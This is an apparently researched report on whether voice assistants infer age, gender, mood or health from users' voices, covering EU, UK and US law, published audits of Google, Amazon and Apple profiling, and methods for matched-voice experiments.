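In Amazon's patent, a server matches users to content, so an advertiser could target people with sore throats without hearing any of them. If a customer came to its website through an advertisement shown only to that group, the advertiser could still conclude that the customer had probably sounded ill.

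Amazon tells UK customers that people review "an extremely small sample of requests" to correct Alexa's mistakes, such as hearing "Boston" when someone said "Austin". Users can opt out. A reviewer listening to a recording will often notice that the speaker is a child or upset, but this differs from software that labels every user.

Cloud voice-analysis firms mostly serve call centres, and some analyse only the words. Genesys, for example, says in *How does the EU emotion AI ban affect customer sentiment analysis* that its software judges customers' sentiment from the language they use.

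After a man died at a house in Arkansas in 2015, police asked Amazon for recordings from an Echo smart speaker there, and Amazon handed them over once the suspect agreed. An attacker who takes over an Amazon account could also play the saved recordings and run any voice-analysis software on them.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data is personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The European Commission's draft guidelines count the voice among these characteristics, according to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026). The definition therefore covers software that judges a caller to be angry from pitch and volume. It does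 not cover written text, so software that reaches the same conclusion from a transcript is excluded.

The law's explanatory text, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system*, does not count merely detecting a raised voice or a whisper as emotion recognition, but it does count concluding that the person with the raised voice is angry. Detecting pain or fatigue does not count either, because these are physical states, not emotions. Confidence is not among the example emotions, but the list is not exhaustive, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) also tre ​at "attitudes" as emotions.

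The table shows how the law applies to these traits. The entries for illness, age and emotion outside work and school follow the draft guidelines.

| What software infers from the voice | Status under the AI Act | Must users be told? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion at work or in education | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | Only where an exception applies |
| Emotion elsewhere | High-risk | Yes |
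| Illness | High-risk | Yes |
| Age or gender | Not high-risk in itself | Yes |
| Race, religion or sexual orientation | Banned | Does not arise |

The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The first ban is narrow: in an example from CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II*, a call centre may not use voice recognition to track its employees' emotions, but the ban does not stop it from tracking its customers'. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the ban reflects employers' and schools' power over people who cannot easily refuse. The ban also covers job applicants and, according to the Dutch regulator, people working from home.

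The duty to tell people has applied since 2 August 2026 and falls on the deployer, the organisation that decides how to use the system. If Amazon ran emotion or age analysis on its own servers for its own purposes, it would probably be the deployer, while someone using an Echo at home would be exempt. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) states that the notice must come no later than a person's first exposure and must reach children too. The duty applies whether the analysis happens live or later, so a company could not avoid it by analysing old recordings. The Act does not, however, require the company to explain why it runs the analysis.

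High-risk systems will also have to meet requirements such as risk management and human oversight. Those duties start on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. A July 2026 law postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). One of the European Commission's examples of a high-risk system is a smart watch that uses voice and heart rate to track its wearer's mood. The watch closely resembles the Halo Band, and it would be high-risk even if only the wearer saw the results.

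Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether the workplace ban covers systems that infer emotion only as a secondary function. This matters for voice assistants, which may infer emotion but whose main purpose is to answer requests. Audio language models often judge emotion from the words even when they receive the sound, so a regulator might also have to decide whether such a judgement rests on biometric data. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice would give the final answer.

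### Inferred health data under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives extra protection to data about health. A company generally needs explicit consent, or one of a few other legal grounds, to process it. A label such as "probable Parkinson's disease" would be health data whether it came from the voice, the words or a shopping history. In 2022 the Court of Justice similarly ruled that the name of someone's partner can count as sensitive data because it indirectly reveals sexual orientation.

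It is harder to say whether an unanalysed recording is health data. A good enough model might detect some illness from most speech, so treating every such recording as health data would bring almost all voice services under the stricter rules. The more practical reading is that those rules apply once a company infers something about the speaker's health or sets out to do so.

Emotions have no special category of their own, and a voice counts as specially protected biometric data only when a company uses it to identify someone. The label "sounds sad" may therefore receive less protection than "may be depressed", even if the same model produced both from the same recording.

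Ordinary GDPR rules can still limit emotion analysis. In a 2022 case that Future of Privacy Forum describes, Hungary's regulator found that Budapest Bank had broken the law by using AI to analyse customers' and employees' emotions from their voices. It ordered the bank to stop, although it had not classed the voice data as biometric. The same year, Britain's regulator warned companies that analysing emotions from biometric data could breach data protection and other laws, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulator warns firms off AI emotional analysis*.

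### Illinois and US children's privacy

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers voiceprints, which are measurements of a voice that can identify the speaker. A company needs informed written consent to collect them and must publish a policy on how long it keeps them, as ConductAtlas notes in an analysis of Amazon's privacy notice. The law is clearly relevant to features like Amazon's voice ID, but less relevant to trait inference, because software can estimate that a speaker is over 60 without producing anything that identifies the person.

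Under COPPA, the US privacy law for children under 13, an online service normally needs a parent's consent before it collects a child's personal information, including a recording of the child's voice. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law, allows a service to take a child's spoken request without consent if it uses the recording only to respond and deletes it immediately afterwards. This exception covers acting on the child's words, but it would not cover using the voice recording to profile the child.

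When the FTC revised its children's privacy rule in 2025, it added voiceprints to the list of personal information but dropped a proposal to add all data derived from a voice. As in Illinois, the law therefore regulates identifying a child by voice more clearly than inferring the child's traits.

COPPA was also the basis of the 2023 case over Alexa, in which the US government accused Amazon of keeping children's recordings indefinitely and failing to delete all of the data when parents asked. Amazon paid $25 million to settle. Employees' access to footage from Ring cameras was the subject of a separate case, although Gizmodo's *Amazon Will Listen to All Your Voice Recordings If You Use Alexa* connects the $25 million with both. Amazon said it kept the recordings to let parents see how their children used Alexa and to improve the service. It also promised to remove child profiles inactive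 for more than 18 months, unless parents objected. The government did not claim in this case that Amazon inferred health or mood from children's voices.

### Harms and benefits

Most of the feared harms from voice profiling in the home, such as higher insurance premiums and higher prices for someone who sounds wealthy or desperate, are still predictions. The evidence of commercial interest is better. In The Conversation's *Shhhh, they're listening*, marketing executives told the author they expected to profile customers by voice within about a decade. They were dissatisfied with existing profiles, which go out of date, mix up people who share a device and rely on customers who sometimes lie.

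A shared speaker could reproduce the second of those problems. If a visitor coughs while asking for the weather, the system might correctly detect the cough but attach the label "ill" to the owner's account. Wrong labels are well documented in experiments. For example, general-purpose models have judged children to be adults.

The evidence on hiring comes from a laboratory test in which an audio model favored a male voice. Emotional manipulation is documented only as a design, in an Amazon patent for a system that would use a person's excitement to help choose which advertisement they hear. Such a system could also approach people when they sound tired or upset. The same information could help the user, since someone with a bad cold might welcome an offer of cough drops.

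The benefits are also mostly unproven. An assistant that noticed a weaker or slower voice could prompt an early visit to a doctor, but the health evidence gives little reason to trust such warnings when they are based on short commands. It might also help people with disabilities by waiting longer for a speaker who pauses often, without guessing why they pause. Child protection has the most support, since Gemini sometimes gave safer answers to a child's voice. Amazon's children's service relies on a parent to register the child, which avoids errors in estimating age but doesn't protect a visiting friend who isn't registered.

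### What users know

Few people seem to realise what a recording might reveal. Kröger, Gellrich and colleagues (2022), in *Personal information inference from voice recordings*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 683 people in the UK, aged 18 to 69. Only 18.7% were at least somewhat aware that recordings can reveal information about physical and mental health. For a simple random sample of that size, the margin of error on that figure would be about three percentage points. Of all participants, 42.5% had never thought about whether personal information could be inferred from speech, and 28.4% had rarely thought about it. Awareness was low even among people who had worked in computer science, data mining or IT security.

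The participants then watched a short educational video. Afterwards they were only moderately concerned, but they were less willing to use voice-controlled devices. Kröger and colleagues concluded from the written answers that many unconcerned people did not know how a company could misuse the data. Some of this lack of concern may have been reasonable, since many of the possible misuses were and still are hypothetical. The survey measured whether participants knew that such inferences are possible, but not whether they knew how often the inferences are wrong.

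The researchers use these results to question "informed consent" as a basis for processing voice data. Someone who accepts an assistant's terms to set timers may understand that the company will receive the request, but not realise that the recording could also be used to estimate their health. The researchers argue that the law should explicitly treat inferences about a person as personal data. That would help with estimates kept after the recording is deleted, if users could find out that the estimates exist.

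## What audits of Google, Amazon and Apple assistants have found

Researchers who audit voice assistants from the outside usually create personas, which are invented users with new accounts and scripted behaviour. They then check which advertisements each persona is shown, or its profile labels, which are categories the company attaches to an account, such as "homeowner". Several audits have found that using an assistant can change a profile. Only one of them, an audit of Google's speakers, set out to test whether the sound of the voice caused the change.

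### Google's labels after neutral commands

Ma and Chen (2024), in *From Speech to Data*, first built profiles from web browsing. They gave ChatGPT a short description of a persona, including gender and age, and had it write questions that such a person might search for. A program then ran the searches in a browser logged in to the persona's Google account, clicking links and scrolling through pages. For the profile they describe in most detail, it ran each of 60 searches ten times.

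The researchers read the resulting labels in My Ad Center, where Google shows users how it categorises them for advertising. The audit covered eight categories: gender, relationship status, household income, education, industry, employer size, home ownership and parenting. None concerns health, mood or confidence, so the audit could not have detected any inferences Google made about those traits.

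Next, the researchers stopped all browsing and played commands to a Nest Mini, a small Google speaker. The commands were meant to be neutral, with words that reveal nothing about the user. The researchers followed each command with one that reversed it, such as cancelling a 20-minute timer they had just set. A synthetic male voice spoke the commands for profiles that Google had labelled female, and a synthetic female voice spoke them for profiles labelled male. If a command left a record of something beyond ordinary assistant use, for example a web search, the researchers deleted the record and dropped the command.

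After about 50 commands in a male voice, two labels on the detailed profile had changed. Household income had gone from "moderately high" to "high", and education from "high school diploma" to "bachelor's". The gender label was still "female". Ma and Chen took the changes as a sign that Google's algorithms use characteristics of the voice.

If the voice caused the changes, it is surprising that the gender label stayed the same while two labels that are much harder to infer changed. Software can identify gender from a voice almost perfectly, while the open models in the HearSay benchmark averaged below chance on income and education. Ma and Chen suggest that 50 commands may be too few to change a gender label, or that Google may have recognised the voice as artificial. But the same 50 commands would have to have been enough to change the two harder labels, and if Google had disregarded the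 voice as artificial, it could not have changed those labels either. Ma and Chen also suggest that Google gives extra weight to its earliest evidence about gender. This is more plausible, because the voice could still affect less settled labels.

Some of the commands were also not completely neutral. The published examples include reminders to water the plants and call the dentist, and a request to add apples and bananas to a shopping list. A company could infer little about income from such requests, but more than it could from a request to set a timer.

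### Where "5 out of the 8" comes from

Ma and Chen report in their abstract that up to five of the eight categories changed after voice commands. The table lists the labels that changed in each of their main tests. A "revealing" command is one whose words suggest something about the user.

| Account | Voice | Commands | Labels that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built by browsing, labelled female | Male | About 50 neutral | Income, education |
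| Built by browsing and commands in a female voice | Male | About 50 neutral | None |
| New, for a male persona | Female | 10 revealing | Seven empty categories filled, with gender as "female" |
| Built by browsing, labelled female | Male | About 50 revealing | Relationship, income, industry |
| The same account | Male | 100 more revealing | Education, employer size |

The headline figure matches only the account in the last two rows, which had five changes in total, three and then two more. Ma and Chen do not say which test the figure refers to, but they document at most two changes for neutral commands.

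The researchers wrote the revealing commands to contradict the existing profile, for instance by suggesting a lower income. The income label then fell from "high" to "average or lower", and the industry label changed from finance to hospitality. A system that used only a transcript could have made the same changes. The gender label, which the words would be less likely to affect, stayed "female" even though the voice was male.

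The closest thing to a direct test of the voice was the account that already had a history of commands in a female voice. Those commands fitted the persona, a mother of a high school student, and included a request for school lunch recipes. Switching to a male voice for about 50 neutral commands did not change Google's labels. Ma and Chen suggest that more commands might have had an effect. That is possible, but the result does not support the idea that Google was revising its labels to suit the new voice.

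### Labels on accounts that nobody had used

Google's labels can easily mislead researchers, as a larger audit shows. For *Echoes of Privacy*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran 1,171 experiments with 24,530 queries over 20 months on Google Assistant, Alexa and Siri. They chose labels that Google might assign, such as "married" or "homeowner", and wrote questions that should make each label obvious. They then played recordings of the questions to the assistants and checked the data the companies held on each account.

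The recordings all used one voice, so the spoken personas differed only in their words. The researchers assumed that the companies did not use voice characteristics for profiling. Their design could not test that assumption, but it works well for showing what happens to labels when the voice stays the same.

They also checked 200 Google accounts that nobody had used. Google had labelled 195 of them "homeowners", 195 "not parents", 195 as working for a large employer and 194 as having a moderately high income. Even if no account lacked more than one of these labels, only

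5 + 5 + 5 + 6 = 21

accounts could have lacked any of them. At least 179 of the 200 therefore had all four without anyone saying a word.

Such default labels can make profiling look accurate. An audit that used only homeowner personas would find Google right about 97.5% of the time, even if Google ignored everything they said. For labels that were not defaults, Google identified married personas correctly 70% of the time but those "in a relationship" only 10% of the time, according to Northeastern University's *Your voice assistant is profiling you*. In the same article, David Choffnes, one of the researchers, points out that advertisers may be paying to reach the wrong people if Google sells access to audiences based on default labels. The researchers did not establish whether Google does this.

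The defaults were also new. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues saw none in spring 2023, but they were common by autumn. An account created that spring could have gained several labels by the end of the year simply because Google changed its practice. Ma and Chen probably ran their experiments after the change, since they used a speech synthesis service that OpenAI released in November 2023.

### Other explanations for the changed labels

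Default labels can explain much of what happened to Ma and Chen's new account. After ten revealing commands, its profile included "homeowners", "not parents", a large employer and a moderately high income. Nearly all the unused accounts had the same four labels. The income label was there before the first command, but the other three categories began as "not enough info". For these three to be defaults, Google would have to add them some time after a person creates an account or first uses it.

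Of the personas whose profiles Ma and Chen built by browsing, one worked in healthcare and another in finance. Before the voice commands began, Google had labelled both as married homeowners without children who had a high school diploma and worked for a large employer. The new account ended with the same five labels. This also suggests that Google did not work out each label from behaviour, because three different personas would be unlikely to share all five if it had.

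Delays make it hard to tell which event caused a change. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found that labels took an average of 18.0 days to appear after spoken queries, compared with 2.2 days after web queries. The two kinds of query pass through different software, so the difference does not mean that Google was analysing the voice. Ma and Chen also noticed that Google updated its records of assistant activity more slowly than its records of web searches.

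Ma and Chen saw sudden changes after about 50 commands and suggested that Google waits for a certain amount of voice data. They don't report how many days the commands took. At three commands a day, 50 would take about 17 days, so a system that updated labels after two or three weeks would produce the same pattern.

Ma and Chen tested whether single commands had caused the label changes. One change to an employment label had come just after someone asked for the capital of Brazil, and another change had followed a reminder to call the dentist. They gave each command to a new account, and neither produced the change on its own, so they concluded that the effect was cumulative. But if labels usually take weeks to appear, the command just before a change is unlikely to be its cause. The delay also weakens their negative results, because an effect of the voice could have appeared after they stopped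 looking.

Neither defaults nor the average web delay of 2.2 days fully explains the change to "high" income and a bachelor's degree. The profile started with different labels, and most effects of the browsing should have appeared within days. However, some delays could have been much longer than average, and a degree would be a reasonable guess for someone whose searches suggested a job in healthcare.

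Google may also revise labels without any new evidence. Suppose each of the eight labels has a 10% chance of changing during the weeks of a test, whatever the user does. The probability that at least two change is

1 − 0.9⁸ − 8 × 0.1 × 0.9⁷ ≈ 19%

With six such profiles, there is a 71% chance that at least one shows two or more changes. The 10% is invented, but Ma and Chen's design cannot measure the actual rate. The two changed labels also come from a single profile that Ma and Chen chose to present.

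To measure that rate, the experiment would have needed some accounts that went through the same browsing and then stayed silent, and others that received the same neutral commands in a voice matching the existing gender label. If the income and education labels had changed just as often in those accounts, the switch to a male voice could not have been the reason. Without these comparisons, which a matched-voice test would include, the experiment does not show that the voice caused any of the changes.

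### The best evidence for a voice effect

The gender label on the new account best supports Ma and Chen's interpretation. They had chosen "prefer not to say" when registering it, so My Ad Center showed no gender. A female voice then spoke commands written for a married man with a high income who worked in finance. After ten commands, Google had labelled the user female and placed them in the finance industry.

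The words should have pointed towards a man, so the voice is a reasonable explanation for the "female" label. This explanation would also fit the other tests if Google uses the voice to fill an empty gender category but not to change an existing label. That would be important because it would mean Google infers gender from the voice and stores it in an advertising profile.

However, this result comes from one account, and a random guess between "male" and "female" would match the voice half the time. Five new accounts that all matched would be much more persuasive, since chance would produce that result only about 3% of the time. The paper also does not present the essential comparison, a new account given the same ten commands in a male voice.

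Ma and Chen interpret the test as showing that the voice determined gender while the words determined industry and income. The industry label fits the words, but the income label does not support their interpretation. It was "moderately high" both before and after the commands, although the persona was supposed to have a high income.

The researchers acknowledge that they used few profiles and only three speakers. They warn that the results may not be statistically significant and should be interpreted conservatively. They also found that some commands never appeared in Google's activity history, so it is uncertain how much of the speech reached the profiling system.

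Their broader claim that Google uses "voice data" for profiling is easier to defend if that term includes the words spoken. They cite Google's privacy information, which states that interactions with Nest devices can influence the ads a user sees. The revealing commands changed labels in the direction their words suggested. *Echoes of Privacy* also found that spoken questions could affect labels, though often inaccurately.

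### What Alexa and Siri did

Amazon's profiling was simpler than Google's. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found that Alexa assigned interests to an account only after shopping commands, not after general questions. Alexa would not label a persona as a parent for mentioning children, but if the persona shopped for a product, Alexa could label it as interested in that type of product. Choffnes says that shopping requests also affected recommendations on Amazon's website.

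The researchers found no profiling by Siri. When they asked Apple for the data on their accounts, the company said it had none. Choffnes called this potentially good news but cautioned that it does not prove Apple makes no profiles, since the researchers had nothing to examine.

An earlier audit, *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem* (Iqbal, Nikkhah Bahrami and colleagues, 2023), examined how using Alexa skills affects advertising. The researchers set up nine personas, each with its own Echo, Amazon account, internet address and single interest, such as fashion, pets, dating or religion. For each persona, they installed the 50 most-reviewed skills in the matching category and used synthetic speech to give each skill the commands its developer suggested. A tenth account had an Echo but no skills, and nobody spoke to the device.

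The researchers then visited the same websites from a browser logged in to each account and recorded what advertisers bid to show ads there. Advertisers often bid more when they know something about the visitor. Bids vary with the day and the website, so the researchers collected them for all accounts at the same time and compared only ad spaces that loaded for every account.

Installing skills made no clear difference to the bids, but after the personas had used them, six of the nine received significantly higher bids than the silent account. The median bid for the pets persona, for example, was about five times as high. Bids for the health and fitness persona were up to 30 times the silent account's average, but were not significantly higher overall.

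Amazon's own data gave more direct evidence of profiling. After the fashion persona used its skills, Amazon listed it as interested in fashion and beauty products. Amazon listed electronics and home improvement as interests for the smart-home persona, though its later list also included pet supplies. Amazon returned interests for only three of the nine personas, and none for the silent account.

Some advertisements also matched the skills a persona had used. The health and fitness persona, which had used a skill that reports air quality, saw an Amazon advertisement for a dehumidifier seven times, and no other persona saw it.

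The silent account, which Ma and Chen's experiment lacked, shows what bids and interests look like when nobody uses the speaker. But each interest had only one account, so many bids could reflect a peculiarity of the same account. The comparison also does not test differences between voices, because the researchers used the same speech synthesis tool for every persona. The personas differed in the skills they used and the words used to operate them.

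Iqbal and colleagues concluded that, to target advertisements, Amazon used at least the record of which skills people used. They did not claim that it analysed how anyone sounded. At the time of the research, Amazon's Alexa privacy pages did not mention using such interactions for advertising. Amazon added this disclosure after the researchers released an early version of the paper.

### The newer assistants

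Google and Amazon have since been replacing the software these audits tested. Gemini is due to take over from Google Assistant on all devices, according to Android Authority's *I upgraded to Gemini for Google Home, but I almost regret it*. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* lists the second-generation Nest Mini, which Ma and Chen used, as compatible. Repeating their experiment on the same speaker could therefore give a different result because the software has changed.

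Alexa has also changed. Amazon's *Order a pizza or buy concert tickets* (2026) describes advertisements that let people buy things during a conversation with Alexa+. Amazon also says that what people share with Alexa on an Echo informs their shopping experience on its website. Amazon does not say in either statement whether the sound of a person's voice affects the advertisements or the shopping experience.

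No published audit of Alexa+ or Gemini for Home appears to vary only the voice. *Balancing Usability and Compliance in AI Smart Devices* (De Clark, Bobkova and Shrestha, 2026) tested an older Google Home Mini, an older Echo Dot and Siri on a laptop in autumn 2025. It examined how easily young people could find and change privacy settings and how well the products followed Canadian privacy law, but not what the companies inferred about users. *Big Help or Big Brother?* (2025) did test for profiling by location, age, gender, wealth and interests, but in AI assistants that run in a web browser.

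Ma and Chen, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, and Iqbal and colleagues looked for profiling mainly in labels, advertisements and bids. An audit of the newer assistants would also have to examine their replies, because an assistant that receives sound directly could respond differently to a child or a tired-sounding adult without storing anything. In *VoxSafeBench*, for example, Gemini 3 Pro gave safer advice in response to some child voices.

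## How to make recordings that differ only in voice

Ma and Chen used only three speakers in their audit of Google's devices, so even a label that changed every time could have reflected a peculiarity of one voice rather than its gender. A matched-voice test, in which invented users say the same words and differ only in voice, needs recordings that rule this out. Psychologists and linguists have worked on a similar problem since 1960 to study how people judge a speaker's language or dialect.

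### One speaker in several guises

To study attitudes to English and French speakers in Montreal, Lambert, Hodgson, Gardner and Fillenbaum (1960) recorded four bilingual men, each reading the same philosophical passage in both languages, and had students rate the speakers. If a different man had read in each language, any difference in the ratings might have come from the men's voices. The researchers added one recording each from two other men and kept each bilingual's two recordings as far apart as possible. The students thought they were hearing ten people.

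Preston (1963) reports in *Evaluational Reactions to English, Canadian French and European French Voices* that both English- and French-speaking students rated the English recordings more favourably. One weakness of this matched-guise technique, Preston adds, is that people may change their voice when they change language. A man might therefore sound less intelligent in French, whatever listeners think of French speakers.

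Lambert and colleagues saw no sign that the students had noticed the repeated speakers. Soukup objects in *On matching speaker (dis)guises* that they offered no direct evidence, such as the students' answers when asked about it. The deception may not matter much anyway. In a pilot test in Oman, a man recognised his aunt speaking both Arabic and Baluchi, and still rated her as much less educated when she spoke Baluchi.

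Purnell, Idsardi and Baugh (1999), in *Perceptual and Phonetic Experiments on American English Dialect Identification*, used the technique outside the laboratory. Baugh, who had grown up around all three dialects in the table below, telephoned landlords in five places near San Francisco. He called each landlord once in each dialect, in random order and at least 30 minutes apart. Every call began "Hello, I'm calling about the apartment you have advertised in the paper." The table shows how often he got an appointment to view the apartment.

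| Area | White residents | African American English | Chicano English | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Palo Alto | 31.7% | 79.3% | 61.9% | 57.6% |
| Oakland | 32.5% | 72.0% | 58.3% | 68.7% |
| San Francisco | 53.6% | 63.5% | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| Palo Alto | 84.9% | 48.3% | 31.9% | 63.1% |
| Woodside | 94.7% | 28.7% | 21.8% | 70.1% |

Calls in the standard dialect succeeded at about the same rate everywhere, while calls in the other two did much worse in the whitest areas. Baugh made all the calls himself, so differences between individuals cannot explain this. However, only his opening sentence was fixed, so his conversations with landlords could develop differently. He also knew the purpose of the calls and gave a different false name in each dialect. A smart speaker is easier to test because it can be given recorded commands, which avoid these problems.

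The researchers also checked whether the guises were convincing. They mixed Baugh's recordings with those of 20 other speakers and asked 421 students to choose each speaker's ethnicity and gender from six combinations. The students gave the intended answer for 84–91% of Baugh's recordings, whereas guessing would be right about 17% of the time. Another 50 students heard only the word "hello", which lasted less than half a second, and identified the dialect 72% of the time.

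The students recognised Chicano English from that one word 80% of the time, but African American English only 46% of the time. Purnell and colleagues therefore warn that Chicano English may have done worst in four of the five areas because Baugh's version of it was easier to recognise. Similarly, an assistant might react more to an old voice than to a sad one only because the old voice was easier to recognise.

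### Four ways to vary the voice

An experimenter can use different people, one actor, text-to-speech software or voice conversion, which alters the voice in an existing recording.

| Method | What else may change | Traits it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Different people read one script | Pace, pauses, reading skill, microphone, room | Age, accent, illness |
| One actor plays several parts | Pace, pauses, exaggeration | Mood, apparent confidence, dialect |
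| Text-to-speech | Pace, synthetic artefacts, expression that varies with the words | Gender |
| Voice conversion | Synthetic artefacts, sometimes clarity or accent | One feature, such as breathiness |

Recording different people gives the most realistic voices. *VIBE* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 audio language models on recordings of 91 actors reading the same 12 sentences, and of 406 people from six first-language groups reading the same paragraph. One model, DeSTA, recommended cooking and yoga more often to women, and hiking and martial arts more often to men. About 46% of its hobby suggestions to one sex would have to change to match its suggestions to the other. The speakers were real, so speech synthesis cannot have caused the difference. But the actors were expressing emotions, and men and women may do that differently.

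Testing for illness requires recordings of real patients, because a synthetic "ill" voice contains only the cues its designer associates with illness. If the designer adds hoarseness and the assistant offers cough drops, the test shows that the assistant reacts to hoarseness, but not that it would detect a real cold. If the assistant doesn't react, the designer may have left out the cue it uses. Synthetic "old" voices have the same limitation.

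Comparing patients with healthy people introduces confounds, as the COVID-19 research showed, because the two groups often differ in age, symptoms and where they make the recordings. A temporary illness allows a better comparison because the same person can read the script with a sore throat and again after recovering, using the same microphone in the same room. Some volunteers should make the healthy recording before they catch a cold, so that practice does not always favour it.

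Actors are better for varying mood and apparent confidence than age or illness, because people can change how cheerful or certain they sound. Using one actor also keeps the body and microphone the same, though an angry reading may be faster as well as louder. Age is harder to imitate. For instance, a man might lower his pitch to sound old, but many men's pitch rises in old age.

Text-to-speech produces any number of commands without reading mistakes or background noise. It works well for testing gender because even a simple synthetic voice can sound clearly male or female. But each preset voice has its own pace and timbre, so switching voices changes more than gender.

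Voice conversion can change fewer features of a voice at once. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues used it to make voices breathy or creaky while keeping the words and the speaker's identity. They acknowledge that the process may have added artefacts. Their comparison recordings had not been converted, so a model could in principle have responded to those artefacts instead of the breathiness or creakiness. Running the comparison recordings through the same software on neutral settings would reduce this risk.

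Voice cloning, in which a synthesiser imitates a person from a short sample, can also change more than intended. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, used three commercial systems to clone the voices of 20 speakers of standard Mandarin and 20 with heavy regional accents. The 67 listeners found the clones easier to understand than the originals, especially when the speaker had an accent. They also thought the accented clones sounded less like the original speakers than the standard clones did. The two groups came from different collections of recordings, so accent may not be the only cause. Still, a test that used clones could underestimate how much accent affects the way an assistant treats real speakers.

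### Why each group needs many speakers

A test with one old voice and one young voice can't separate the effect of age from other differences between the two speakers. The older person may also have a deeper voice, a slight lisp or an unusual way of saying "timer". Recording a thousand commands from each person would measure the difference between these two people precisely, but not show whether age caused it.

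*Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* includes a test in which five speakers, each with a different English accent, read the same three passages. If a model reacted differently to the Nigerian speaker, the reason could be the accent or anything else about that person's voice.

Preston's experiment shows that results from a single speaker can be misleading. Eight bilinguals each recorded a passage in English and French, and students rated them on 18 traits. The speakers formed four pairs, matched by sex and type of French. In nearly every comparison, there were almost twice as many significant differences between the two people in a pair as between the two languages. When one member of a pair was rated higher in English than in French, the other was about as likely to be rated lower as higher, so an experiment with only one of them could have reached the opposite conclusion.

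A calculation shows how extra speakers help. Suppose the average pitch of women of the same age varies with a standard deviation of 20 hertz. If pitch follows a bell curve, two randomly chosen women will differ by

2 × 20 ÷ √π ≈ 23 hertz

on average. The averages of two groups of 12 women will typically differ by only 23 ÷ √12 ≈ 6.5 hertz. More recordings of the same two women would leave the gap at about 23.

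Statistical tests need to account for the similarity between recordings of the same speaker. One of the collections used by Lin and colleagues has 24 people reading the same 400 sentences, but only four people for each accent. The researchers kept each speaker's recordings together when they calculated how easily chance could produce their results. Treating each sentence as independent would have made the evidence look stronger than it was.

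### Whether synthetic voices can replace real ones

Several studies from 2026 compare models' responses to synthetic and human speech, and most find similar results. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (Wei, Liao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a matched-voice test. It tests whether accent affects models' answers to spoken multiple-choice questions, first with ordinary synthetic voices, then with clones of three real speakers' voices, with American, British and Indian accents. The table shows how much each model's uncertainty about its answers changed with the accent, where 0 means no change.

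| Model | Synthetic voices | Cloned real speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.100 | 0.096 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.060 | 0.053 |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 0.125 | 0.027 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 0.096 | 0.098 |
| Phi 4 | 0.103 | 0.112 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that the patterns of bias closely match and that the models keep their relative rankings. Four of the models kept nearly the same scores, although two of them swapped places. Gemma 3n E2B, however, went from the most sensitive to the least. The experiment had only one real speaker for each accent, and the clones were synthetic. It did not test age, health or mood, and the results concern answers to exam-style questions rather than inferences about the user.

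*Hearing is Believing?* (2026) tested whether models give in to a user's mistaken opinion, using recordings of three people and one synthetic voice reading the same 100 maths questions. The results were mostly similar across voices, but on one measure Qwen2-Audio scored 23.5 with the synthetic voice and between 25.5 and 36.2 with the three people. The gap between the highest and lowest human scores was larger than the gap between the synthetic voice's score and the closest human score.

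*Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) replaced synthetic speech with the original human recordings and found that each model's pattern of results stayed almost the same, with rank correlations above 0.9. A high rank correlation means that the order stays similar, but the scores can still shift. When *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026) replaced recordings of dialogues with synthetic versions, the safety ratings given by three models all rose slightly, by 0.014 to 0.031.

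An experiment should therefore never compare real voices in one group with synthetic voices in the other. If both groups are synthetic, any constant shift caused by synthesis cancels out. Synthetic voices are a reasonable way to test whether an assistant reacts to gender or accent, but the evidence supports them much less for age or illness, where the synthesiser may not reproduce the relevant features at all.

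### The stimulus check

Before an experiment begins, a stimulus check tests whether the recordings differ only in the intended way. Liu and colleagues used such a check, the "carrier gate", in their study of gender stereotypes. Their synthetic voices were supposed to sound equally male or female whatever the topic. But modern synthesisers adapt their expression to the text, so a voice might have sounded more feminine when reading about nurseries. Any effect on the models could then have come from the sound instead of the topic.

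The researchers ran all 180 recorded passages through two gender classifiers trained on different collections of speech, and neither assigned the wrong gender to any passage. They then tested whether the topic affected pitch, each classifier's score, or a combined measure that also included formants. Of the 12 tests, four in each language, only the one for one classifier's scores in Spanish gave a result below the usual threshold of p = 0.05 (p = 0.018).

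With 12 independent tests, chance alone would produce at least one such result 46% of the time. The Spanish difference was also tiny. Average scores differed by at most 0.007 between topics, compared with about 13 between the male and female voices. The size of a difference is more informative here than its p-value, because a small study can miss a large difference and a precise study can detect a trivial one.

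The gate shows that each voice stayed stable across topics, but not that the voices were typical of men and women, since each language had only one male and one female voice. It also relied on software to judge the voices, and software can miss what people hear. In the cloning experiment with Mandarin speakers, listeners heard a difference in how well cloning preserved accented and standard voices, but embeddings showed no reliable difference once the researchers allowed for each speaker's normal variation. *No-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026), which tests cloning on queer and transgender voices, similarly warns that automatic classification often fails for voices in ambiguous ranges.

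A full check therefore also needs listeners who don't know the purpose of the experiment or which group a speaker belongs to. They should judge the intended trait and anything else that might differ by accident, such as mood, accent and recording quality.

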